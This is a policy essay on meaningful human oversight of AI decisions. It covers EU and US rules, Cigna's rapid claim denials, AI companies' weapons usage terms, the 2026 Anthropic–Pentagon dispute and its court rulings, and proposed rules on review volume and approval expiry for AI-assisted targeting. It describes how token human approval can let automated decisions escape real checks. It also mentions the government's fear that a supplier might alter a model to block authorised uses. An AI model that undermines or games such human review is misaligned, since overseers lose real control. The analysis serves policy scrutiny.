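The EU AI Act's most concrete human oversight requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate, although these are the fields where a false match can do the most damage.

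The word "separately" makes this stronger than Uber's unanimity rule, because two people who decide together may defer to each other as well as to the software. But the Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, and the log would look the same whether the two people examined the result carefully or just clicked quickly.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 is still untested even in civilian use. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

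### 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-documented case of token review in the United States comes from health insurance. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) draws on internal records of a Cigna system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures the insurer accepted for it. If they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said he could sign off 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

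Cigna disputed the account. It described the system as simple sorting software, not AI, that sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. It also said the review took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it. Those points make the harm smaller, but the review was still token. The doctors had the authority to pay the claims and the medical training to judge them, but their review fell short on data and time. The 1.2-second average is strong evidence of this because no one can read a medical file that fast.

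The following year, California passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. An insurer's software may no longer deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by claiming that its system is too simple to count as AI.

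The law lists what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time, so the time he spends is evidence of whether he considered it. This seems better than setting a minimum, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes while he does something else. It also lets review time vary with the case, since a disputed blood test takes less reading than a disputed operation.

### A law that let employers exempt themselves

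New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules then narrowed that phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

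Much like the test in SCHUFA, this one depends on how much the score influences the decision, but in New York each employer applies it to itself. A company can decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, conclude that the law does not cover it, and publish nothing. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might have broken it, used no such tool, or decided that its tool did not qualify.

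Official enforcement did no better. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The law's threshold has some basis, since recruiters do sometimes treat a score as one factor among several. The mistake was to let the regulated party judge a fact that only it could see, without requiring it to record its reasons. A weapons clause that applied only where the model "substantially determines" the choice of target would repeat this mistake, and an army could also say that its reasons are classified.

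### Could these tests work for weapons?

Regulators also suggest checking what reviewers actually decide. In 2019 the ICO suggested that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019)). The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they could override the system without being penalised. Guidance from ADGM, the financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or reject an output, and why.

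A rejection rate is easy to calculate, but reviewers can easily fake it. If the officer in the invented case rejected 12 of the 240 proposals at random, his rate would match a perfect reviewer's, but on average he would catch fewer than one of the 12 mistakes. An auditor therefore needs to know which proposals were wrong, or at least the reason for each rejection. A rate of zero over thousands of proposals is more informative, because it means either that the software makes no mistakes or that nobody is catching them.

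The table sets out the tests by what they measure. The last one is the AI Act's requirement of a second person.

| Test | Who uses it | Could it transfer to weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | EU guidelines, the British regulator, the AI Act | Yes. Armies already assign authority by rank, but the officer must also be safe from punishment for refusing. |
| Data seen | EU guidelines, the Dutch regulator, California's insurance law, the Amsterdam appeal court | Yes, and it is the most useful of the tests. The officer needs evidence that did not come from the software. Interviews have no direct equivalent. |
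| Time | None of these laws sets a minimum; ProPublica used it as evidence against Cigna | Partly. It can expose a review that was physically impossible, but a single minimum would not suit both a ship's gun and a planned strike. |
| Actual rate of changes | The British regulator in 2019, ADGM | As a warning sign only. Officers can fake it, and accurate software lowers it. |
| Causal weight of the machine's output | The EU court in SCHUFA, the UK Act, New York City | Partly. It catches splitting between suppliers, but the customer must not be the one who applies it. |
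| Separate second reviewer | The AI Act, for biometric identification | For planned strikes, if the second person examines the evidence independently. Urgent defence leaves no time for it. |

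## What limits have AI companies written, and what did the 2026 Pentagon dispute show about them?

An AI company can demand more of its customers than the law does. It could, for example, require an army's approvers to check evidence that did not come from the software, much as the Dutch regulator expects civilian reviewers to do. No company's published weapons terms are that specific, and in 2026 the Pentagon rejected much simpler terms.

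### What the public terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using the company's models to build or run software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to arm drones. The ban applies even if a person approves the strike. The army in the invented case would breach it with the first of its 240 proposals.

The policy lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions" in a government contract if it considers the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions that let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude but kept the ban on "the design or use of weapons". By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*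 (2026). In talks that winter, Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions but insisted on keeping two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". If a ban covers only autonomous warfare, adding a person to the process can make a forbidden use permissible.

The public policy has a stricter rule about human approval for civilian decisions. If a customer uses Claude to help decide on a loan, a job application or a tenancy, a "qualified person" must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person needs the authority to change it and the training or experience to evaluate it. European regulators look for the same authority and competence, though the policy sets no requirement on the time or evidence for the review. As the court summarised it, the Pentagon restriction did not require such a review for a strike.

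Anthropic could not copy this rule unchanged into a weapons contract, because the rule exempts internal "drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that stops short of the final recommendation. A language model does much of its targeting work at those stages. The policy's rule for machines would suit a weapons contract better. If Claude's output moves dangerous equipment without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and halt it at any moment. Equipment that loses its connection must come to a stop or remain in a safe condition. An attack drone that keeps flying after jamming cuts its link would not meet that requirement.

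OpenAI's public rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. Its October 2025 policy also forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in national security and other sensitive fields "without human review". The policy doesn't specify what that review must involve, so one as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim might count.

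Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the targeting system that US forces later used in Iran. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and its revised principles commit it to "appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon's directive also uses the word "appropriate", and neither document sets a minimum.

Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models forbids military and warfare uses, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. xAI's 2025 policy bans work on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, but has no rule about autonomous weapons or human approval. An army's private contract with an AI company usually matters more than any of these public policies.

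### From the January memo to the designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

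Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. A clause based on that distinction would have exempted the ship's gun but been hard to apply to a drone that protects a trench by attacking the artillery shelling it.

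Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for cases in which "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a national security system. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

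Amodei refused in public on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's formal letter reached Anthropic the same day.

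In his written justification for the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any other part in operations. Still, Michael's objection to the phone call is fair. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer, so the parties have to write any exceptions to a ban in advance.

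### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the supply-chain statute. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

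The challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation, which left Lin's injunction in place. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions it considered authorised.

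Lin had examined a similar fear and found little support for it. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic has so far won under one statute and lost under the other. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

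The litigation is about whether the government may exclude a supplier, so it has not settled what "lethal autonomous warfare" means or whether a strike still counts as such if a person approves it. The two courts also disagree about what provoked the government. In its April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses the "impetus" for the designation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. If the D.C. Circuit is right, a company can lose its defence business over a contract term alone, and a more demanding clause on human approval would carry the same risk.

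### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page sets a narrower limit. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

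The parties amended the agreement on 2 March after talks about surveillance. The new text forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys, and the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned that month over the agreement. She said lethal autonomy without human authorisation and surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight deserved more deliberation than they got.

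OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work in February, and Google reportedly did in April. OpenAI has published its weapons clause, but few companies have, so outsiders cannot easily compare it with what its competitors signed.

### Would a token approver satisfy these clauses?

Amodei's limit covered weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". On an ordinary reading of "entirely", one person with a working reject button is enough to keep people in the loop, so the limit would cover neither the invented case nor Lavender.

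That result doesn't fit Amodei's reason for the limit, which was that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. A model does not become more reliable when an officer signs whatever it chooses. In the invented case, an officer who approves everything lets through all 12 wrong proposals, just as if he were not there. A definition that matched Amodei's reason would depend on whether the person's review could catch the model's errors.

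Anthropic could answer that Amodei was writing a public statement, not a contract. He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. A court that read the ban in light of that purpose might hold that an officer who exercised no judgment was effectively out of the loop. But Anthropic would have to win that argument after the strikes, and the customer could cite the word "entirely" and a complete set of approvals.

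The reliability argument also makes the limit temporary. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, but objected to using the models of early 2026 to power them. He named no error rate or test that a later model would have to meet. As models improve, the Pentagon can claim that the reason for the ban no longer applies, and without an agreed test neither side could prove its case.

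OpenAI's clause is easier to satisfy. A customer can say that a model does not direct a weapon "independently" if an officer approves its proposals. The clause also applies only to "autonomous" weapons, and the officer's approvals would make the weapon semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. A further phrase bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require "approval by a human decisionmaker", but a token approver can meet that requirement by approving whatever the model proposes.

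The words "requires human control" could even mean that the clause forbids nothing. The directive requires judgment, not control, and US diplomats deny that IHL requires human control as such. If the Pentagon holds to that view, there may be no case in which law or department policy requires human control. A court would probably resist this reading, because courts try to give every clause some effect and the contract's next sentence cites the directive. It might instead read "human control" as shorthand for the directive's standard of appropriate judgment.

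### A rule the customer can rewrite

A contract clause that repeats the customer's own policy still gives the AI company a remedy. Outsiders normally cannot enforce an internal Pentagon directive, but OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department violated its terms. That remedy has some value if the department breaks its own rule and OpenAI finds out, but none if the department changes the rule first.

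OpenAI says that later changes to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons would make no difference, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude that this appears to be wrong, based on the contract's published wording, Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law.

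Based on the wording, the department has a stronger argument than OpenAI, unless an unpublished clause fixes the date of the law and policy that apply. The only weapons policy cited with a date, the directive of 25 January 2023, appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, and "applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force at the time.

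The question became practical in June, when the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. If the new version is weaker, the answer will determine what the department may do with OpenAI's model. Even if OpenAI wins completely, it will keep only the 2023 text, which doesn't define "appropriate".

A company that wants to rely on outside rules could attach a dated copy to the contract and state that later changes to those rules do not loosen the contract's limits. It could also refer to a rule that the customer cannot change alone. The Senate's draft defence bill would be such a rule for the Pentagon if it became law. A company that writes its own definition avoids the problem of later amendments but has to get every word right. In "out of the loop entirely", for example, the word "entirely" can defeat the purpose by letting token human approval satisfy the limit.

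### Who should decide what is allowed?

The Pentagon's case starts from accountability, because voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict a weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

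The dependence he describes is real, since the government allowed six months to replace Claude. An army that buys models from five companies, through a dozen contractors, would also struggle in practice to follow a different definition of autonomy for each company.

This is a strong argument against a supplier that judges missions one at a time. Michael accused Anthropic of this because one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin's order records that Amodei had already assured the department that the company had no objection. The argument is weaker against a general condition that the customer knows before it signs. A buyer who dislikes the condition can choose another supplier, and if the seller offers to help with the switch, "veto" is a poor description of the seller's position.

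The companies' best argument is that they have seen how their models fail. A limit on use is then like a crane's load rating, which stays the same whatever the buyer has a right to lift. "Any lawful use" cannot replace such a limit, because a use can be legal and still be beyond what the model does well. The legal requirements for using algorithms in military targeting are also unresolved, as Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes.

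The Pentagon can reply that it also tests Claude. The department and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those evaluations. The department may well know more than the company about how Claude performs on military tasks. Amodei offered joint research on reliability, which might have produced a test that both sides trusted, but by his account the department did not accept.

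### Limits built into the deployment

OpenAI supplements its written limits with other safeguards. It provides its models to the department only through the cloud, runs its own safety software around them, and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", a model running on the weapon itself. The Russian drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia was this type of weapon. A cloud-only model cannot guide such a drone, regardless of what the customer calls it or who approved the flight.

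But the cloud limit restricts where the model runs, not who makes the decision. The software in the invented case could run in the cloud and send all 240 proposals to the officer's screen. A cloud model could also send targets to a launcher over a data link, with no officer involved. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers, which are programs that check how customers use the model. A classifier that reads prompts cannot detect whether an officer looked at the evidence.

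Anthropic had less technical control over the Pentagon's use than some reports suggested. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the company also restricted the two uses through safeguards built into its models. But Lin's order calls the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. The company could not see the department's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude recorded for each one.

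It is therefore odd that the government treated Anthropic as the company likely to interfere with its software. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over safety software that it runs and updates itself, and the department signed with it anyway. Perhaps officials expect a company that has accepted the lawful-use standard not to block anything lawful. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests they may instead have been punishing Anthropic. Either way, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that builds a limit into a military model would be wise to get the customer's written consent, since the government may otherwise describe the limit as sabotage.

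### Weapons software without a contract

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) described misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six cases involved people who used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The Russian cases included freelancers working on a swarm of autonomous kamikaze drones. In Yemen, a group used Anthropic's programming tool in place of software engineers to develop guidance code, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

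Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software (Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026)).

The Russian freelancers had not negotiated any terms with Anthropic, so only the public policy applied to them. Its ban on weapons software covers their work whether or not a human is in the loop or gives approval. Anthropic could stop them only by noticing what they were doing, not by wording the policy better. It could notice because it monitors its commercial service in a way that it cannot monitor the Pentagon's classified networks.

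The case also exposes a gap in the government contracts. The freelancers were using Claude to write drone software, and such software can run on the aircraft without Claude or any connection to Anthropic. If a Pentagon contractor did the same with OpenAI's model, the model would not "independently direct" any weapon. The cloud-only rule would not help either, because a model in the cloud can write code for a computer on a drone. It is also unclear whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers programming. An engineer could review every line of the code before the drone flew, and nobody would have to approve the target it chose.

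## When must a person decide, and with how much time?

An engineer who approves a drone's code, perhaps months before the drone finds a target, and an officer who presses a button ten seconds before impact both make a human decision. As far as the public knows, the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with the Pentagon don't specify when the person must act or how long the decision should take. To specify both, a usage policy has to control four separate quantities.

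Suppose the software in the invented case proposes a truck as a target at 10:00. The officer opens the file at 10:04 and approves the strike at 10:06. A drone hits the truck at 10:46, and until 10:45 its operator could have called it off.

- The review time is how long the officer spends on the decision, here two minutes.
- The age of the approval is the time between the approval and the use of force, here 40 minutes.
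- The time left to cancel is how long somebody can still stop the strike after the approval, here 39 minutes.
- The default is what happens if nobody answers. The software might drop the truck from its list at 10:10, or it might send the drone anyway.

A policy needs to control both the time available for review and the time between approval and action. The officer could study the truck for an hour, and the approval could still be a week old when the drone arrives.

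### Does time pressure make people follow the machine?

Time pressure makes people worse at judging for themselves. In *The PERFORM Study*, which compared language models with hospital residents on obstetrics and gynaecology cases, a time limit cut the residents' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%, while the models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. A reviewer that much less accurate than a model would struggle to catch its mistakes, although the residents in this study were not reviewing the models' answers.

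The evidence that hurried people rely more on software is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The countdown raised their average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it).

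The experts gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without the countdown. In those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This suggests that time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent, though there were only 19 such cases in each condition. The AI also helped overall, as experts with both the countdown and the AI came closer to the truth than experts with neither.

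Other results suggest the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people accepted AI advice more often when they had more time to decide. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. People who faced higher stakes took longer but still tended to defer to the AI when it was wrong, although the difference from the low-stakes group was not statistically significant.

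The best evidence on future officers is fairly encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, after statistical adjustment, against 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. (The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count trials with correct advice.)

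The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and nothing happened if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the software is consistently accurate. The software in the invented case is right 95% of the time. Unlike the officer in that case, the cadets all had the protection of committing to an answer before they saw the advice.

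### Forced delays and judging first

After a major rail crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, British railways introduced the Welwyn Winder, a handle that a signalman had to turn for a couple of minutes before he could make certain dangerous changes. The designers hoped that he would use the time to think. Gould, Cox and colleagues tested a computer version in *Now Check Your Input* (2016). In the laboratory, 33 students copied six-digit numbers, some of which the software secretly altered, and had to wait zero, three or six seconds before confirming them. Longer waits led to more checking. But when the researchers repeated the test with online workers, longer waits led the workers to switch to other activities, and the delay became less effective.

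A more recent paper, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), tested delays on people answering science questions with an AI's help, with 30 people in each group. Participants who trusted the AI highly over-relied on it less often when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing its answer. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer, meant for people who trusted the AI too little, did not help. The two waits addressed different problems, so the comparison is imperfect, but a pause plausibly does more good when people already have an answer to examine.

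Having people judge before they see the AI's answer has stronger support. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* by asking trainee teachers to choose a plan and a rationale for classroom problems. One group of 72 recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and another group of 76 saw the AI's answers first. When the AI was wrong, 53.5% of the judge-first group's final answers were correct, compared with 37.3% of the other group's. The judge-first group copied the wrong advice completely in 25.8% of cases, and the other group did so in 46.8%. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well.

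Even the group that judged first copied a quarter of the wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that making people think before they accept advice generally works better than giving them explanations, but that three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first also takes time. In an older experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), hurried people were faster and about equally accurate when they saw the AI's advice at the start.

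Targeting adds a difficulty that these experiments did not have. If the officer's queue contains only objects the software has classified as targets, he knows how each one was classified before he opens its file. To judge independently, he would need a queue that also included objects the software had rejected, with a safeguard against striking one of them by mistake.

### Why limit volume instead of setting a minimum time?

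A usage policy could require a minimum time for each approval. One Israeli officer reported a review time of 20 seconds for Lavender, a figure that Kahn and colleagues doubt. A 20-second minimum would allow 1,440 approvals in an eight-hour shift. In the invented case, 240 proposals in 480 minutes leave two minutes each, so the army would already comply with a two-minute minimum.

Even a 15-minute minimum per file could fail. An officer could open eight files at once, wait for the timers to run out, approve all eight and open the next eight. He would get through all 240 before the end of the shift, and the log would show 15 minutes for each. Like the online workers, he could do something else while he waited.

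A limit on volume starts from the time an adequate check takes. If that is 15 minutes, one officer can make 32 checks in 480 minutes. The general rule is:

decisions per shift ≤ approvers × minutes each spends examining proposals ÷ tested minutes per check

The army would need eight officers to review all 240 proposals (7.5, rounded up). If each officer could examine files for only six hours of the shift, because of breaks and other duties, each could make at most 24 decisions and the army would need ten officers.

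The 15 minutes are an assumption, and a real customer would have to measure the figure. The customer could give officers past cases, some with known errors, and vary the time allowed. The tested time would be the shortest in which officers catch an agreed share of the errors. If buildings take longer to check than vehicles, each kind of target needs its own figure, and the total must fit into the minutes available.

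US law has for decades set a similar rule for laboratory staff who check Pap test slides for signs of cancer. The limit followed a scandal over "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed through slides. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, according to the rule as quoted by ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners. That allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. The 100 slides are an "absolute maximum" and must not be used as a performance target. A supervisor sets a lower limit for each person if necessary and reassesses it at least every six months. According to the fuller text on OMB.report, the personal limit depends partly on rechecking 10% of the slides the person passed as negative.

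The rule also addresses some obvious ways to evade it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), screeners must record how many slides they examine and their hours, including work for other laboratories. A New York State draft from the Wadsworth Center (2026) counts only the hours a person spends examining slides.

Laboratories nevertheless found more room under the limit of 100 slides a day when machines began to help. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (CAP Today, 2010) reports that US regulators allowed up to 200 slides a day with one machine and 170 with another. It describes a counting method in which a slide counts as half if the person looks only at the areas the machine picked out. CAP Today also carried a recommendation to average no more than 70 slides a day, because a higher volume lowers accuracy and can cancel the benefit of the machine. An army could similarly count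 a glance at a machine-selected image as half a check. ASCT, however, reasonably objected that the limit of 100 was older than the technology and left too little flexibility. Basing the limit on how long an adequate check takes in tests addresses both concerns. If better software cuts that time to five minutes, and a new test confirms it, one officer may make 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

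The volume limit is harder to evade than a minimum time because it depends on things an auditor can count, whereas no record shows whether an officer was paying attention. A customer could understate the time per check, list officers who were not there or hide some of the decisions, but each would leave false records that could be compared with duty rosters and launch logs. The limit also gives officers less reason to hurry, since one who finishes early cannot approve a thirty-third target. He could still approve 32 in ten minutes and rest for the remainder of the shift, but the times in the log would show this, as they did with Cigna's doctors.

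Under the limit, one officer would leave 208 of the 240 proposals undecided, and about 198 of those would be genuine military targets. The army would have to assign more officers, build better tools for checking or accept fewer strikes.

### How long should an approval last?

In the truck example, the approval is 40 minutes old at impact, but the information behind it may be older. If the drone video dates from 9:30, the officer's knowledge of the scene is 76 minutes old by then. An expiry rule should therefore count from the last observation of the target, not from the signature. Otherwise the customer could renew an approval every half hour without looking at the target again. Each renewal should also count as a new decision under the volume limit.

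The right period depends on the target. A parked truck may leave within minutes, while a bridge will still be there tomorrow, though with different people crossing it. The customer could use its surveillance archive to measure how often a truck had moved, or civilians had arrived, after 10, 30 or 60 minutes, and the parties could then agree on an acceptable risk. A time limit also avoids the objection several states raised to the UN wording on the "moment of engagement", that nobody can name the exact moment of a strike, because the approver only has to name the latest moment it could happen.

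An approval can safely last longer if someone can still cancel the strike. An operator with live video and a working abort button can react when a child walks up to the targeted truck. The time left to cancel has to be long enough for the operator to notice the child, decide and send the command, and for the weapon to respond. If these steps take 20 seconds in total, an abort button that works for only 15 seconds can't stop the strike.

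When jamming cuts the link to a weapon, nobody can react. A usage policy could limit the blind interval, which runs from the last moment a person could both see the target and stop the weapon until impact. This interval may be 20 seconds for a drone that loses its link just before it reaches a truck its operator has marked, but it is at least 40 minutes for a drone that searches for a target on its own for that long. A one-minute limit would allow the first drone and forbid the second.

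Some changes should end an approval before it expires. On 1 September 2026, the Chair of the UN group made a related proposal that a weapon's settings should not change substantially without human authorisation, whether or not the weapon was in operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye objected that weapons need enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their missions when communications fail. It suggested that a person could instead authorise the later use of the modified system. That is sensible for a software update, which officers can test before anyone uses it, but riskier for a weapon that changes its own target settings in flight, because a person might have to give the authorisation before knowing what the change would be.

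### If nobody answers

An officer's failure to answer does not show that he examined the target and agreed. He may be asleep, overloaded or cut off, or his screen may have frozen.

The default matters even more once there is a volume limit. If the officer in the invented case properly checks 32 proposals and the software treats silence as consent, the other 208 strikes go ahead without review, including, on average, about ten of the 12 mistakes. Those 208 strikes would not go ahead if the software treated silence as refusal.

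There is also a psychological reason to treat silence as refusal. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If silence counts as consent, an officer with doubts can let a strike go ahead by doing nothing, and may feel less responsible for it than if he had to approve it.

A usage policy could put these rules as follows:

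1. In any shift, approvers may decide no more proposals than the total minutes they spend examining them, divided by the tested minutes per check.
2. Every approval has an expiry time, which runs from the last observation of the target. The customer may not apply force after that time. A renewal requires a new observation and counts as a new decision.
3. An approval ends immediately if the target leaves the area the approver recorded, if people or objects the approver did not consider appear near it, or if the customer changes the weapon, software or data source behind the proposal.
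4. Only an approver's recorded answer counts as approval. Silence, a lost link or an expired timer counts as refusal. A weapon must break off its attack when the approval ends.

Under the fourth rule, a customer may use a weapon that cannot break off an attack only if it will strike before the approval expires. The third rule still cannot protect a child who arrives during the blind interval, so that interval needs its own limit.

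### What about missile defence?

Rules that require a 15-minute check and count silence as refusal would prevent a warship's gun from stopping an incoming missile. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second and the radar detects it 18 kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds before it hits the ship.

People are not reliably better than machines when they have only seconds to decide. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

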